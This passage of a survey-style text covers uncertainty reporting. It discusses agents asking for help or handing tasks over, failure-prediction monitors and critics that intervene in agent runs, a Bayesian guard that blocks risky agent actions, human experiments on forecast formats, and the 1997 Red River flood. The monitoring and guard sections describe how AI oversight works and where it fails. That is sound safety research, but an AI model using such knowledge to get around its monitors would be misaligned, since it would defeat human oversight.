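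Lin and colleagues describe a similar problem in deciding when to ask for help. An agent that continues may learn whether it needs help, but it may also do something irreversible, after which help is worth less. They contrast opening the wrong file, which is easy to undo, with sending an email to the wrong person. If opening the wrong file is a loss of 1, emailing the wrong person a loss of 10,000 and asking a loss of 20, the agent never needs to ask before opening a file, but it should ask before sending the email if the chance of a wrong recipient exceeds 0.2%. Another option is to withhold whole classes of irreversible actions from the agent in advance. This is coarser, but it limits the damage when the agent's confidence in single steps is unreliable.

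Where a model should look for help depends on why it is uncertain. Only the user can clarify an ambiguous request, but a search or a specialist may supply a missing fact.

### Equal risk, different remedies

Two runs of an agent can carry the same risk of failure, yet one should be handed to a stronger model and the other stopped. Suppose success scores 1, failure −1 and quitting 0, and handing the task to a stronger model subtracts 0.05. In both runs, the agent has an 80% chance of failing if it continues. The stronger model would succeed 90% of the time in run A but only 20% of the time in run B, where the agent has already thrown away something it needs.

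| Option | Expected payoff in run A | Expected payoff in run B |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| Hand over | 0.75 | −0.65 |
| Quit | 0 | 0 |

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, argue that a monitor should estimate the intervention advantage, which is the gain from stepping in now over continuing. For an intervention i and a history h, it is

E[payoff | do i, h] − E[payoff | continue, h]

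This is 1.35 in run A and −0.05 in run B. If a monitor reports only the 80% risk, its users can't tell the runs apart. Recalibration can't help, because it would change the reported risk in the same way for both runs.

Zhang and colleagues measured the advantage on ALFWorld's household chores, using two small open models as agents. They replayed each run to a chosen point, then separately tried continuing, handing over to an expert, and quitting. When the predicted risk of failure was above 70%, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting was best in 48%.

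Two controllers differed only in what they were trained to predict. The one that predicted failure fell short of the best option by 0.513 on average, and the one that predicted the payoff from handing over fell short by 0.094. In a separate test, recalibrating a confidence score cut its calibration error from 46.3 to 0.6 percentage points but did not improve the decisions based on it.

The advantage persisted in a live test on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the stronger model.

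| Policy | Tasks handed over | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over when failure looks likely | 48% | 37% |
| Controller trained on the results of each option | 35% | 45% |
| Hand over every task | 100% | 40% |

The evidence is strongest for these chores. When the only intervention was to have the same model check its own answer, the gain was small on mathematics problems and indistinguishable from zero on questions that require combining several documents. Even on the chores, the better controller's average payoff was only 0.03 higher than that of quitting every task immediately. The live test also doesn't separate the benefit of better handovers from that of stopping hopeless runs sooner. The training data came from an environment that researchers could replay, which they can't do with a patient or a live customer account.

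Stepping in can also spoil a run that was going well. Suppose a share s of the runs that a monitor flags would have succeeded without help. If stepping in rescues a share r of the failures and disrupts a share d of the successes, the success rate among flagged runs changes by r(1 − s) − ds. With r at 10% and d at 5%, stepping in raises that rate by 4 percentage points if s is 40% and lowers it by 2 points if s is 80%.

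*Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) reports that when language-model critics interrupted agents that usually succeeded, the agents did worse, in some cases catastrophically. Agents that usually failed gained at most about 1 to 3 points. A pilot that estimated how often interruptions rescued failing runs and how often they disrupted successful ones correctly predicted when interrupting would help, so a developer can check whether a critic is likely to help before turning it on.

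### Planning with uncertain forecasts

A planner that uses simulated futures runs each candidate plan through all of them and picks the plan with the lowest average loss. Büyüktahtakın describes a more careful version that arranges the futures in a tree, with a new branch for each piece of news. The plan can then prescribe different releases after different news, but it must prescribe the same release for futures that have had the same news so far. The tree grows quickly, reaching 2,187 paths in a week with three possible inflows a day. A method that takes less computation is to plan a few days ahead, carry out only the first action and plan again the next morning.

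A planner can also limit the probability of harm. Suppose the reservoir holds 95 million on the morning of day 4, when releasing 4 million has the lowest expected penalty. If the aim is instead to save as much water as possible while keeping the chance of a spill at or below 10%, the operator should release only 3 million. A spill then happens only if 13 million arrive, which has a 5% chance. The limit doesn't depend on how much would spill. A limit of 1% is impossible to meet because the channel can't carry enough water, so the planner also needs a rule for when no release can meet the limit.

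Small daily risks accumulate, as they do with daily prediction intervals. If the chance of a spill is 1% on each of 30 independent days, the chance of at least one spill is 26%.

A planner with a set of distributions instead of one can use the worst-case rule from the section on ranges to choose a whole plan, but it may later abandon that plan.

*UAMDP* (Koren, Peretz and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these ideas. It uses Thompson sampling to draw one possible model of the environment, simulates futures from that model and searches for a good sequence of actions. It ranks actions by conditional value-at-risk, the average return in the worst few percent of simulated futures. After each action, it updates the probabilities it assigns to possible models and plans again.

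In one test, the system moved money among cash, an S&P 500 fund and a bond fund. Its Sharpe ratio (average return divided by volatility) was 1.74, compared with 1.54 for the best baseline, which used a forecasting network called PatchTST. The system fell at most 5.1% from a peak, compared with 12.1% for that baseline. Another baseline, which used a Gaussian process, fell at most 5.15%, but its Sharpe ratio was 1.16. Koren and colleagues describe the ratios as daily, but they are probably annual, because a daily ratio of 1.74 would normally mean gains on about 96% of days, and the system gained on 57%.

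It is hard to tell which part of the system helped. Removing either the focus on bad outcomes or the random draw of a model lowered the Sharpe ratio by 0.262 and the service level in a stock-ordering test by 0.067. Koren and colleagues also define a limit on the probability of leaving a safe region, but they switched it off in both tests. The planner focuses on the worst few percent of outcomes, so it depends on forecasts of extremes, which the system understated. Its 95% intervals for the S&P 500 contained only 90.2% of outcomes. The paper's proof that the method matches the best possible plan is unconvincing, because it evaluates each plan in the model the system drew rather than in the real environment.

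### A limit that reverses its own plan

Limiting the chance of a spill to 5% is the same as requiring the 95% quantile of the water level to stay within the reservoir's capacity. An operator who reapplies this limit every morning may reverse a plan that met the limit when it was made.

Suppose the operator wants the cheapest plan with at most a 5% chance of a spill. On Monday, there is a 10% chance that Tuesday's forecast will show a storm. If it does, the chance of a spill is 40% unless the operator makes an emergency release, which costs 50. A gentle release on Monday costs 3 and removes the risk.

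| Plan | Average cost | Chance of a spill, as judged on Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Release gently on Monday | 3 | 0% |
| Do nothing, even if a storm appears | 0 | 4% |
| Make an emergency release if a storm appears | 5 | 0% |

On Monday, doing nothing is the cheapest plan within the limit. If a storm appears on Tuesday, the chance of a spill rises to 40%, and the operator has to make the emergency release. Applying the limit day by day therefore costs 5 on average, more than the gentle release the operator rejected on Monday.

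The reversal happens because Monday's 4% risk is an average over possible Tuesdays, some with a 40% risk and the rest with none. A plan can therefore meet a limit on average and still exceed it in some cases.

Expected cost does not cause such reversals. If the operator puts the cost of a spill at 200, doing nothing in a storm has an expected cost of 80, compared with 50 for the emergency release, and that comparison is the same whether the operator makes it on Monday or on Tuesday. A planner can therefore start with the last day and work backwards, using an equation that Büyüktahtakın gives as the basis of dynamic programming:

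Vₜ(s) = minₐ { cₜ(s, a) + E[Vₜ₊₁(next state)] }

Here Vₜ(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s at time t onwards, and cₜ(s, a) is the immediate cost of action a.

An operator bound by the 5% limit can also work backwards. The operator would foresee that a storm on Tuesday would force an emergency release, compare 5 with 3, and release gently on Monday. Committing to Monday's plan would also avoid the reversal, but the operator would have to accept a 40% chance of a spill if a storm came. Conditional value-at-risk can cause the same kind of reversal when a planner recalculates it at every step, as Koren and colleagues' system does.

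### Robots that ask for help

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) use prediction sets to decide when a robot should ask for help. In their system, KnowNo, a language model proposes four possible next steps, adds "an option not listed here", and gives each of the five a probability. Conformal prediction uses past cases to choose a threshold, and the prediction set contains every option above it. If only one option is in the set, the robot carries it out. If there are several, it asks a person, who picks the right one or stops the robot if the right one is missing.

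The robot can therefore choose a wrong step only when the set leaves out the right one, so with 85% coverage it chooses correctly in at least 85% of cases. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues score each past task by the lowest probability the model gave to a correct step. The resulting threshold covers the whole task, even though earlier actions affect later steps. They calibrated on 400 examples and tightened the threshold so that the guarantee holds with 99% confidence for the particular examples they collected. An 85% target then requires calibrating for about 89%.

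| Task | Target | How often the robot asked | Right plan | Task completed | Right plan without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food over several steps | 75% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials | 76% | 74% | 41% |
| Moving and disposing of items in an office kitchen | 85% | 67% of trials | 87% | 76% | 62% |

Both robots met their targets, but they asked for help so often that a person had to stay nearby. The method makes up for a weaker language model by asking more questions. When Ren and colleagues replaced the kitchen robot's model with GPT-3.5, without running the physical robot, the system still chose the right plan 87% of the time but asked for help in 86% of cases.

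The guarantee assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks and that people answer correctly. It also assumes that the text given to the model describes every relevant object and that the robot can carry out its plan. The last assumption did not hold for the kitchen robot, which had the right plan in 87% of its tasks but completed 76%.

KnowNo's rule for asking also ignores how serious a mistake would be. Ren and colleagues describe a robot told to put "the bowl" in a microwave when one of the bowls is metal and could start a fire. The coverage target counts that mistake the same as putting a block on the wrong side of a bowl. A robot that compared pL with c would ask about the metal bowl at a much lower risk of error than it would about the block.

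Later systems are designed to ask less often. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) trained the language model with a penalty that applies when its prediction set contains the right action and at least one other. They tested a small model on errands in a simulated grid world, with six possible actions at each step and a 95% target. Before training, the model's sets always contained all six actions, so it met the target by asking at every step. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced questions to 12.7% of steps, and adding the penalty reduced them to 9.7%. The penalty also raised the share of errands completed without any question from 41% to 50%. With a 96% target, the penalty reduced questions only slightly, from 14.4% of steps to 13.3%.

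*Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) has teams of robots choose their actions again in a different order before they ask a user. In two of the five cases where a robot's prediction set contained several actions, choosing again reduced the set to one action.

### Asking and blocking when hypotheses disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a learner that asks for help when its plausible models disagree, instead of relying on calibration cases. The learner imitates a person in a world that never restarts, so a single mistake could have permanent effects. It considers many models of how the person behaves and updates their probabilities as it observes the person. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it, and hands control to the person with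 the remaining probability.

Suppose one plausible model gives a 70% chance that the person goes left and a 30% chance of right, and another gives 40% and 60%. The learner goes left with probability 40%, goes right with probability 30% and asks with the remaining 30%. It asks only when the plausible models give different probabilities, so if both gave 70% and 30%, it would never ask, even though the person's next move would still be uncertain.

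The main theorem shows that events that would have been very unlikely with the person in control throughout stay unlikely when the learner acts, even though it starts out knowing nothing about the person. The learner's questions also quickly become rarer. These results assume that one of the learner's models describes the person correctly and that the person is always available to take over. They do not protect against harmful things the person would have done anyway.

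*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guard that blocks an agent's dangerous actions. The guard calculates how likely a proposed action is to cause harm under each plausible hypothesis about the world, and blocks the action if the risk could be too high under the true hypothesis. A simple version uses the highest of these probabilities.

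| Hypothesis | Probability, given the data | Chance that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 0.1% |
| B | 5% | 1% |
| C | 1% | 30% |

The average chance of harm is 0.44%, so a guard that allows any action with an average below 1% would let this one through, but a guard that uses the highest figure, 30%, would block it.

The highest figure is a valid upper limit as long as the true hypothesis is among those counted as plausible. If the true hypothesis starts with probability w, the chance that its probability ever falls below δw is at most δ. With w at 10% and δ at 1%, the guard should therefore keep every hypothesis with a probability of at least 0.1%. With at least 99% probability, the limit then holds at every step, even if the data are not exchangeable.

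This protection becomes very restrictive when there are many hypotheses. If the true one starts with a probability of one in a million, the guard has to keep hypotheses with probabilities as low as one in 100 million, and it may then block almost anything. Someone also has to define harm, and a neural network can only approximate the necessary probabilities. Bengio and colleagues leave the step from theory to a practical guard as an open problem. Blocking an action helps only if not acting is safe. An insulin pump that blocked every dose would eventually harm its user, so the guard would also have to estimate the risk of doing nothing.

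## What people do with reported uncertainty

The rule in the previous section compares the risk of an error with the cost of avoiding it. A program can follow that rule easily, but people rarely do, even when they have all the numbers. In a weather forecast experiment described in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014), 155 students saw the chance of frost every day and knew what each kind of mistake would cost. Only two mentioned comparing the costs when they described their strategies afterwards. A reported probability may still improve decisions without that calculation, and several experiments have tested whether it does.

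### Salting roads for 120 days

In LeClerc's study, 304 students (average age 19.5) managed a road maintenance company for 120 simulated winter days. Each day they saw a forecast of the overnight low, then either paid $1,000 to salt the roads or risked a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Salting was better whenever the chance of freezing was above 16.7%. Students learned the actual temperature after each decision. A good player could win about $5 to $10 in real money.

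One group saw only a forecast temperature. Each of the other three groups also saw either the chance of frost as a percentage, that chance as a number of days out of 100, or a recommendation on whether to salt. The temperature forecasts were off by an average of 3.3°F in one half of the game and 6.5°F in the other, but the stated probabilities were reliable in both halves.

LeClerc scored each decision by its expected cost, so bad luck did not make a sound decision count as a mistake. Hullman and colleagues criticize much research on AI assistance for scoring decisions by their outcomes. The table shows how much more each group's decisions cost per day than the best policy's, in simulated dollars.

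| Forecast | Good forecasts, seen first | Poor forecasts, seen second | Poor forecasts, seen first | Good forecasts, seen second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | 140 | 521 | 453 | 179 |
| With a recommendation | 127 | 459 | 382 | 169 |
| With a percentage | 91 | 355 | 452 | 165 |
| With days out of 100 | 89 | 320 | 400 | 165 |

Among students who started with the good forecasts, both ways of stating the chance of frost led to significantly better decisions than temperature alone, and the benefit grew when the forecasts got worse. Both findings also appear in the title of Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*. But among students who started with the poor forecasts, the format made no significant difference in either half. The favourable result comes from only 150 of the 284 students whose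 data LeClerc analysed.

Trust followed a similar pattern. Among students who started with the good forecasts, trust ratings averaged over the good and poor forecasts were 2.6 out of 5 with percentages, 2.8 with days out of 100, and 2.1 with temperature alone. Trust fell when the forecasts got worse, and the size of the drop did not differ significantly between formats. Starting with poor forecasts also lowered trust in the later good ones, which students rated 2.4 after two simulated months of poor forecasts, compared with 2.9 when they saw the good ones first.

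Stating the chance of frost mainly reduced unnecessary caution. When that chance was just below the break-even point, students given percentages salted on 10% of days, compared with 30% for students given only temperatures. When it was just above, students given percentages failed to salt on 65% of days, compared with 51% for the others. Students who reported a cut-off for salting put it at about 31% on average, almost twice the right level.

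These missed precautions cost little in the game, because at a 20% chance of frost, leaving the roads unsalted costs $1,200 on average, while salting them costs $1,000. The same habit would be much more expensive for the reservoir operator, who should release an extra million cubic metres if there is more than a 2% chance that doing so prevents a spill of the same size. The chance of frost in LeClerc's experiment was never below 10%, so the results don't show that people respond well to small probabilities of disaster.

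Recommendations also had a surprisingly weak effect. LeClerc quotes a general in the US Army Corps of Engineers who told atmospheric scientists in 2013 that having 61 models of a storm track was not helpful, and that "We need less data and more decision-level information." The recommendations in the experiment were decision-level information, and a student who followed them every day would have had no avoidable cost. Yet the group that received them did not do significantly better than the group that received only temperatures. During the poor forecasts, the advice was to salt every day, although frost came on only about a third of nights. Students who couldn't see the probability behind the advice may have taken the frost-free nights for false alarms.

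### Ranges and trust in the source

Forecasters often worry that a range will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested this concern with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 participants read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a number, some saw the number with a range, and some saw the number with a statement that it "could be somewhat higher or lower".

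| | Single number | With a range | With a verbal statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number (1 to 7) | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers (1 to 7) | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

Only the verbal statement reduced trust significantly. When the researchers combined their four online experiments, numerical ranges reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and verbal statements by 0.55. Ranges had almost no effect on trust in the source. The pattern was the same for immigration figures, and people's views on immigration did not change how they reacted to the uncertainty.

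In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of the BBC News website answered questions about an article on unemployment. Those who read that the rate had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" considered the figure slightly more uncertain than did those who read only 3.9%, but trusted it and its source just as much.

These results should reassure anyone who publishes ranges, at least about how readers respond the first time they see one. Readers did not have to act on the numbers and never found out that one was wrong. The numbers also described the past or present, so the experiments can't show whether giving a range protects a forecaster's reputation after failing to predict a flood.

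### Prediction sets for people who classify

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tried to separate the benefit of seeing several possible answers from the benefit of knowing how unsure the model is, which the size of the set indicates. They recruited 450 people online and gave each person one of three tasks: recognizing an object from a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, naming the emotion in an online comment, or deciding what kind of thing a name in a sentence refers to. Participants worked without help, with the model's three most likely answers, or with a conformal prediction set. They saw the correct answer after each choice, and their pay rose with accuracy.

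The three-answer lists and the prediction sets contained the right answer about equally often, and participants knew how often. Each effect size below is a difference in average accuracy divided by the typical spread between participants.

| Task | Average size of prediction set | Three answers compared with no help | Prediction set compared with no help | Prediction set compared with three answers |
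|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 1.7 | 0.3 (not significant) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

In the emotion task, accuracy was 59% with prediction sets and 55% with three answers. Most of the advantage came from cases where the set contained a single answer. When Cresswell and colleagues repeated the task with a method that produced slightly larger sets, accuracy fell to 57%, because fewer sets contained a single answer.

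People with prediction sets did better than people without them, but not always better than the model. In the emotion task, the model's first choice was right 67% of the time, and participants would have done better to copy it. People with prediction sets also did worse than unaided people on some kinds of object that the model recognized poorly.

Because the sets helped most when they contained one answer, a single prediction with a probability might have worked just as well. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues compared the two in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024). They asked 600 people to label 16 images each, choosing from 1,000 labels, and paid them $4 plus 25 cents per correct answer. Participants saw no prediction, the model's top prediction with its probability, its top ten with probabilities, or a prediction set without probabilities.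 Twelve of the 16 images had heavy blur, snow or frost added, which the model had not seen in training.

Overall accuracy was 41% without predictions, 63% with one prediction, 64% with ten and 66% with a prediction set. The differences between formats were much larger for some kinds of image. On easy distorted images, accuracy was 90% with one prediction but 80% with a prediction set, although both contained the right label every time. On hard distorted images, the results depended on the size of the sets.

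| Display | Contained the right label (sets of about 30) | People were right | Contained the right label (sets of about 91) | People were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | – | 24% | – | 52% |
| One prediction | 0% | 17% | 10% | 41% |
| Ten predictions | 60% | 36% | 20% | 30% |
| Prediction set | 90% | 45% | 90% | 51% |

Wrong predictions with probabilities attached did harm on the second group of images, where people shown no prediction clearly did better than those shown one or ten. Prediction sets avoided that harm, but people who had to read through 91 labels did no better than people who saw only the image. The sets' advantage also depended on luck, because their coverage guarantee does not extend to distorted images. They still contained the right label here because they grew so much, but distortions that made the model confidently wrong could have produced small sets without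 it.

Participants didn't seem to notice which display helped them most. They offered to pay between $1.70 and $1.84 to use their display again, with no clear preference for any format, although the displays had raised their earnings by less than a dollar. A developer therefore can't choose a format just by asking users which one they like.

### Confidence in words

Language models usually express doubt in words. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. Those who used it relied less on its wrong answers and were right more often when it hedged, especially in the first person. Verbal statements of uncertainty reduced trust in official statistics, but less trust is an improvement when an answer is likely to be wrong. Hedges need to be reserved for doubtful answers, because if a model hedges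 on every answer, users can't tell from the hedges which ones to check.

Whether people rely on an answer depends heavily on the exact words that introduce it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people would do so for each of many phrases.

| Phrase | Share who would rely on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
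| "I'm quite sure it's" | 92% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of 4, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so the order of neighbouring phrases means little. Even so, a developer who swapped "pretty sure" and "quite sure", thinking they were synonyms, could nearly double the share of users who act on an answer.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compares people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal probabilities. The difference is called the calibration gap. If the model gives an answer a 60% chance of being right and readers infer 85% from its explanation, the gap is 25 percentage points. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well readers' confidence and the model's probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones.

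Steyvers and colleagues found that people generally overestimated the answers' accuracy, especially when the explanations were longer. Both gaps shrank when the researchers adjusted the wording of the explanations to match the model's confidence. How well this works depends on how accurate the model's confidence is. The agents in the earlier section made forecasts of success that were far too high late in a task, so matching the wording to such forecasts would pass the overconfidence on to the user.

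Stating low confidence can also lead people to take more risk. In an experiment in *Uncertain About Uncertainty*, participants made decisions from pictures of temperature forecasts. Between 32% and 41% of them, depending on the spread shown, took more risk when the forecaster expressed low confidence than when the forecaster didn't mention confidence. They may have concluded that they could ignore a doubtful forecast of cold, although low confidence also makes a severe frost more likely. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a page of design guidance, recommends testing hedges with a system's actual users because measures against overreliance can backfire.

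### How people misread ranges

The 90% interval for the reservoir's inflow on day 4 runs from 2 to 8 million cubic metres. One mistake is to read 8 as a hard limit and plan for no more, although there is a 5% chance of 13. Labels can encourage this mistake. In their first experiment, van der Bles and colleagues labelled the ends of a 95% interval for unemployment "minimum" and "maximum", which, taken literally, rule out any value outside the interval. A forecaster can avoid this misreading by stating the chance of an outcome above the upper end.

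Feedback may help too. Cresswell and colleagues' participants saw the right answer after each response, and they chose answers outside their prediction sets about as often as the sets omitted the right answer. This shows that they did not treat the sets as limits, but not that they rejected the sets that were wrong. Choosing outside the set is not always wise, though. In an experiment by Straitouri and Rodriguez, cited by Zhang and colleagues, people were more accurate when they had to choose from the set than when they could pick any of 16 labels.

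Another mistake is to treat every value in an interval as equally likely. Someone who spreads the probability evenly between 2 and 8 would put the chance of an inflow above 5 at 50%, when it is 15%. Readers' beliefs may also affect which values in a range they consider likely, as in research on climate change and gun laws cited by van der Bles and colleagues. Giving the median or mean along with the range should help, and doing so had little effect on trust in the experiments above. If the decision depends on one threshold, the forecaster can state the chance of crossing it, as LeClerc did with frost.

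Readers can also take a wide range as a sign of incompetence. Earlier research that van der Bles and colleagues describe found that some people took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while others took them as a sign of the opposite. In their own second experiment, doubling the width of the range did not significantly reduce trust in the number or its source, but it also did not significantly change how uncertain people thought the number was. Readers noticed the range but mostly ignored its width, perhaps because they had nothing to compare it with. Telling an operator that a range is "twice as wide as usual for this time of year" would provide that comparison.

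An operator in a hurry may ignore the range. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that ambiguous reports of uncertainty reduce trust when people already have a lot to think about, and their own results suggest that long lists are hard to use even without a deadline. This is a concern for systems such as the one in Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin's *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026), which gives operators with only minutes to act a map of where leaking hydrogen will spread, with confidence bounds. Flehmig and colleagues argue that well-calibrated bounds let operators judge how reliable each forecast is, but only a test with operators can show whether they would look at the bounds under pressure. The chance of reaching a flammable concentration would be quicker to read than a map of bounds.

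### From volunteers to professionals

The evidence for reporting intervals is weaker than the evidence for reporting uncertainty in general. The students in LeClerc's study benefited from seeing the probability of the event they had to act on, and the experiments with ranges measured trust instead of decisions. A forecaster who knows the user's decision should therefore report that probability first and the interval as a supplement.

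It is unclear how well results from students and online volunteers apply to people who use forecasts at work. Professionals know their own costs better and have usually seen many forecasts fail. In a hypothetical task with ice-thickness forecasts, experts made more economical decisions than non-experts and inferred more uncertainty from the same information, but the forecast format had no consistent effect on decisions. Studies of students could therefore overestimate an effect on experts, who already allow for unstated uncertainty.

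Experience can also change how much people rely on a model. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Tan (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced an AI tool that flags blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of its flags at first, but only 12% by the second year. Some radiologists rejected half of the flags, and others accepted nearly all.

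Goldsmith-Pinkham and Tan did not compare ways of reporting uncertainty. A rise in agreement could mean either that the radiologists learned to trust a good tool or that they stopped checking it. Follow-up scans somewhat support the first explanation. Some patients had another scan within 30 days after a radiologist diagnosed a clot that the tool had not flagged. In 54% of those follow-up scans, neither the radiologist nor the tool found a clot. Many of the original diagnoses may have been wrong, although treatment could have cleared some of the clots.

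A drop from 30% to 12% is large compared with most of the format effects in this section, and an hour-long experiment would miss it. LeClerc's 120 simulated days come closest to long-term use, and in that study the order in which students saw good and bad forecasts erased the benefit of stating probabilities. A hospital or dam operator who wants to know which format works should therefore compare formats over months of real use, including a period when the forecasts are poor.

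## The safety argument for reporting uncertainty

Reporting uncertainty may improve decisions in an experiment without making a deployed system safer. It prevents harm only if the system can detect when it is likely to be wrong and someone can intervene. The argument that reporting uncertainty makes deployed systems safer has five premises.

1. Deployed systems make errors that cause harm.
2. Some of these errors are foreseeable from information that the system already has.
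3. A report can carry that information to someone else.
4. Whoever receives the report can act on it in time.
5. The harm avoided is greater than the cost of reporting plus any new harm that the reports cause.

Each of the five premises can fail on its own, and a flood in 1997 tested them all. The forecasters used a conventional river model rather than a neural network, but the same argument applies to both.

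### Forty-nine feet at Grand Forks

The Red River flows between Grand Forks, North Dakota, and East Grand Forks, Minnesota. In late February 1997, after a winter of record snowfall, the US National Weather Service published two forecasts for the peak of the spring flood. It expected 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell, and 49 feet with normal amounts. The record, set in 1979, was 48.8 feet.

Neither figure came with a margin of error, although past forecasts for East Grand Forks had been off by about 10%, or 5 feet, according to the National Research Council's *Communicating Uncertainties in Weather and Climate Information* (2003). City officials added 3 feet to the 49-foot figure and prepared for 52 feet.

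The higher figure in the forecast, 49 feet, was roughly a median. *Service Delivery*, a chapter of the National Weather Service's own review, notes that the river had reached or passed the higher figure in 6 of 12 outlooks. Many people took 47.5 and 49 feet as the lowest and highest possible peaks. Others treated 49 as exact, and those who saw it as uncertain put the margin at 1 to 6 feet, according to an analysis by Roger Pielke quoted in *El Niño Policy Issues*, from Oceanography in the 21st Century. Because the city had survived 48.8 feet, the forecast made many residents feel ready.

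A blizzard on April 5 and 6 then brought one to three inches of precipitation. The agency took until April 14 to work out the effect, and until then it kept repeating its forecast of 49 feet. A National Weather Service timeline shows how quickly the forecasts changed after that.

| April 1997 | River level (feet) | Forecast peak (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 14th, afternoon | 43.7 | 50 |
| 17th, midday | 49.6 | 50 to 50.5 |
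| 17th, evening | 50.9 | 51.5 to 52 |
| 18th, morning | 52.0 | 53 |
| 18th, evening | 52.6 | 54 |

The levees gave way at river levels between 51.6 and 53 feet, and the river peaked at 54.35. The National Weather Service (1998) put the damage in and around the two cities at $3.6 billion. Nobody died as a direct result of the flood.

The city could have used the missing margin to make a rough estimate of its flood risk. Suppose the peak followed a normal distribution centred on 49 feet. The chance of passing 52 feet was 31% if the 10% margin was the average size of past errors, or 16% if it marked the edges of a 90% interval. Even at 16%, the expected cost of a $3.6 billion loss is more than $500 million. Nobody knew beforehand that the damage would be so large, but the early outlook had helped the US Army Corps of Engineers obtain only $8 million for flood protection.

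The dispute over blame began at once. Lynn Stauss, the mayor of East Grand Forks, told flood victims that they were not at fault for lacking flood insurance, because they had trusted the forecast. "They not only missed it, they blew it big," he said of the forecasters in Benson's *National Weather Service to blame for error in flood crest?* (1997). Ten years later, in MPR News' *Lessons from the flood* (2007), the mayor said that residents would have been better prepared if the National Weather Service had been more precise or had stressed the uncertainty. The agency replied that it had never presented its forecast of 49 feet as completely reliable.

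Todhunter (2011), in *Caveant admonitus (“Let the forewarned beware”)*, faults both sides for focusing on the most likely outcome and neglecting the worst case. The National Research Council adds that officials wanted a single number that the science could not support, and so handed their responsibility to the weather service. Pielke argues that the town should decide how much risk to run. That seems right, but a town can't make that decision if it receives a median without knowing that it is one.

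### Why not just build better models?

Few people deny that deployed systems make harmful errors, but a critic could say that the money should go into preventing errors instead of reporting them.

The flood gives this objection some support, because a more detailed model could have removed much of the error. The National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology* reports a 3.8-foot gap between the river's actual peak and the level that the agency's model gave for its simulated flow. It attributes 2 feet of the gap to the river's very gentle slope, which makes the same flow produce different levels as the water rises and falls. It attributes another 0.8 feet to bridges and 0.4 feet to the model's failure to capture the highest flow, and leaves 0.6 feet unexplained.

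But the forecasters did not have that model in April 1997. They were already using a method for giving probabilities on the Des Moines River, but moving it to the Red River would have taken several years and a new model. They could have counted their past errors, which they had on record, without either. Even a better model would have left some uncertainty, because ice made the river's level at one particular flow vary by as much as 6 feet that April alone.

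### Errors on unfamiliar ground

Past errors are a poor guide to future errors when conditions are new, and new conditions are often the most dangerous. This is the best objection to the premise that a system can predict some of its errors.

Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give the example of a network that reads handwritten postcodes. If the input is a squashed bug instead of a digit, the network still has to divide its probability among the ten digits, because it has no option for "none of the above". Adding that option would require training data for everything that isn't a digit. They add that ensembles and conformal prediction don't solve this problem, because both can fail in the same unfamiliar situations.

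Language models have a version of this problem that gets worse as they improve. Developers can train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal state and estimates the chance that its answer is right. But if the model gets almost every training question right, the probe has hardly any failures to learn from and may be overconfident on harder questions. New hard questions are expensive, and *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (Hager, Zeng and Andrews, 2026) cites a set of 398 that cost about $120,000.

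One remedy is to make a copy of the model worse, either by adding random noise or by training it to unlearn correct answers, so that the copy is uncertain about easy questions. A probe trained on the copy gave better-calibrated estimates for the original model on hard science questions, with little loss on easy ones. The tests used multiple-choice questions and three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, so the method may not work as well for an agent on a long task.

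The premise still holds because it requires only that *some* errors be foreseeable. At Grand Forks, the forecasters had no measurements of the river above 48.8 feet, so any forecast of 49 feet relied on extending a curve past its last data point. The software did this automatically. After the flood, the agency recommended that the software clearly warn forecasters whenever this happens.

Such a check takes little effort, and developers of neural networks can do the same for each input. It will miss cases where every input is ordinary but the combination is new. So although a warning is good evidence of danger, its absence is much weaker evidence of safety. Rudner and Toner likewise advise designing systems on the assumption that a confident model could still be wrong.

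### What a report can leave out

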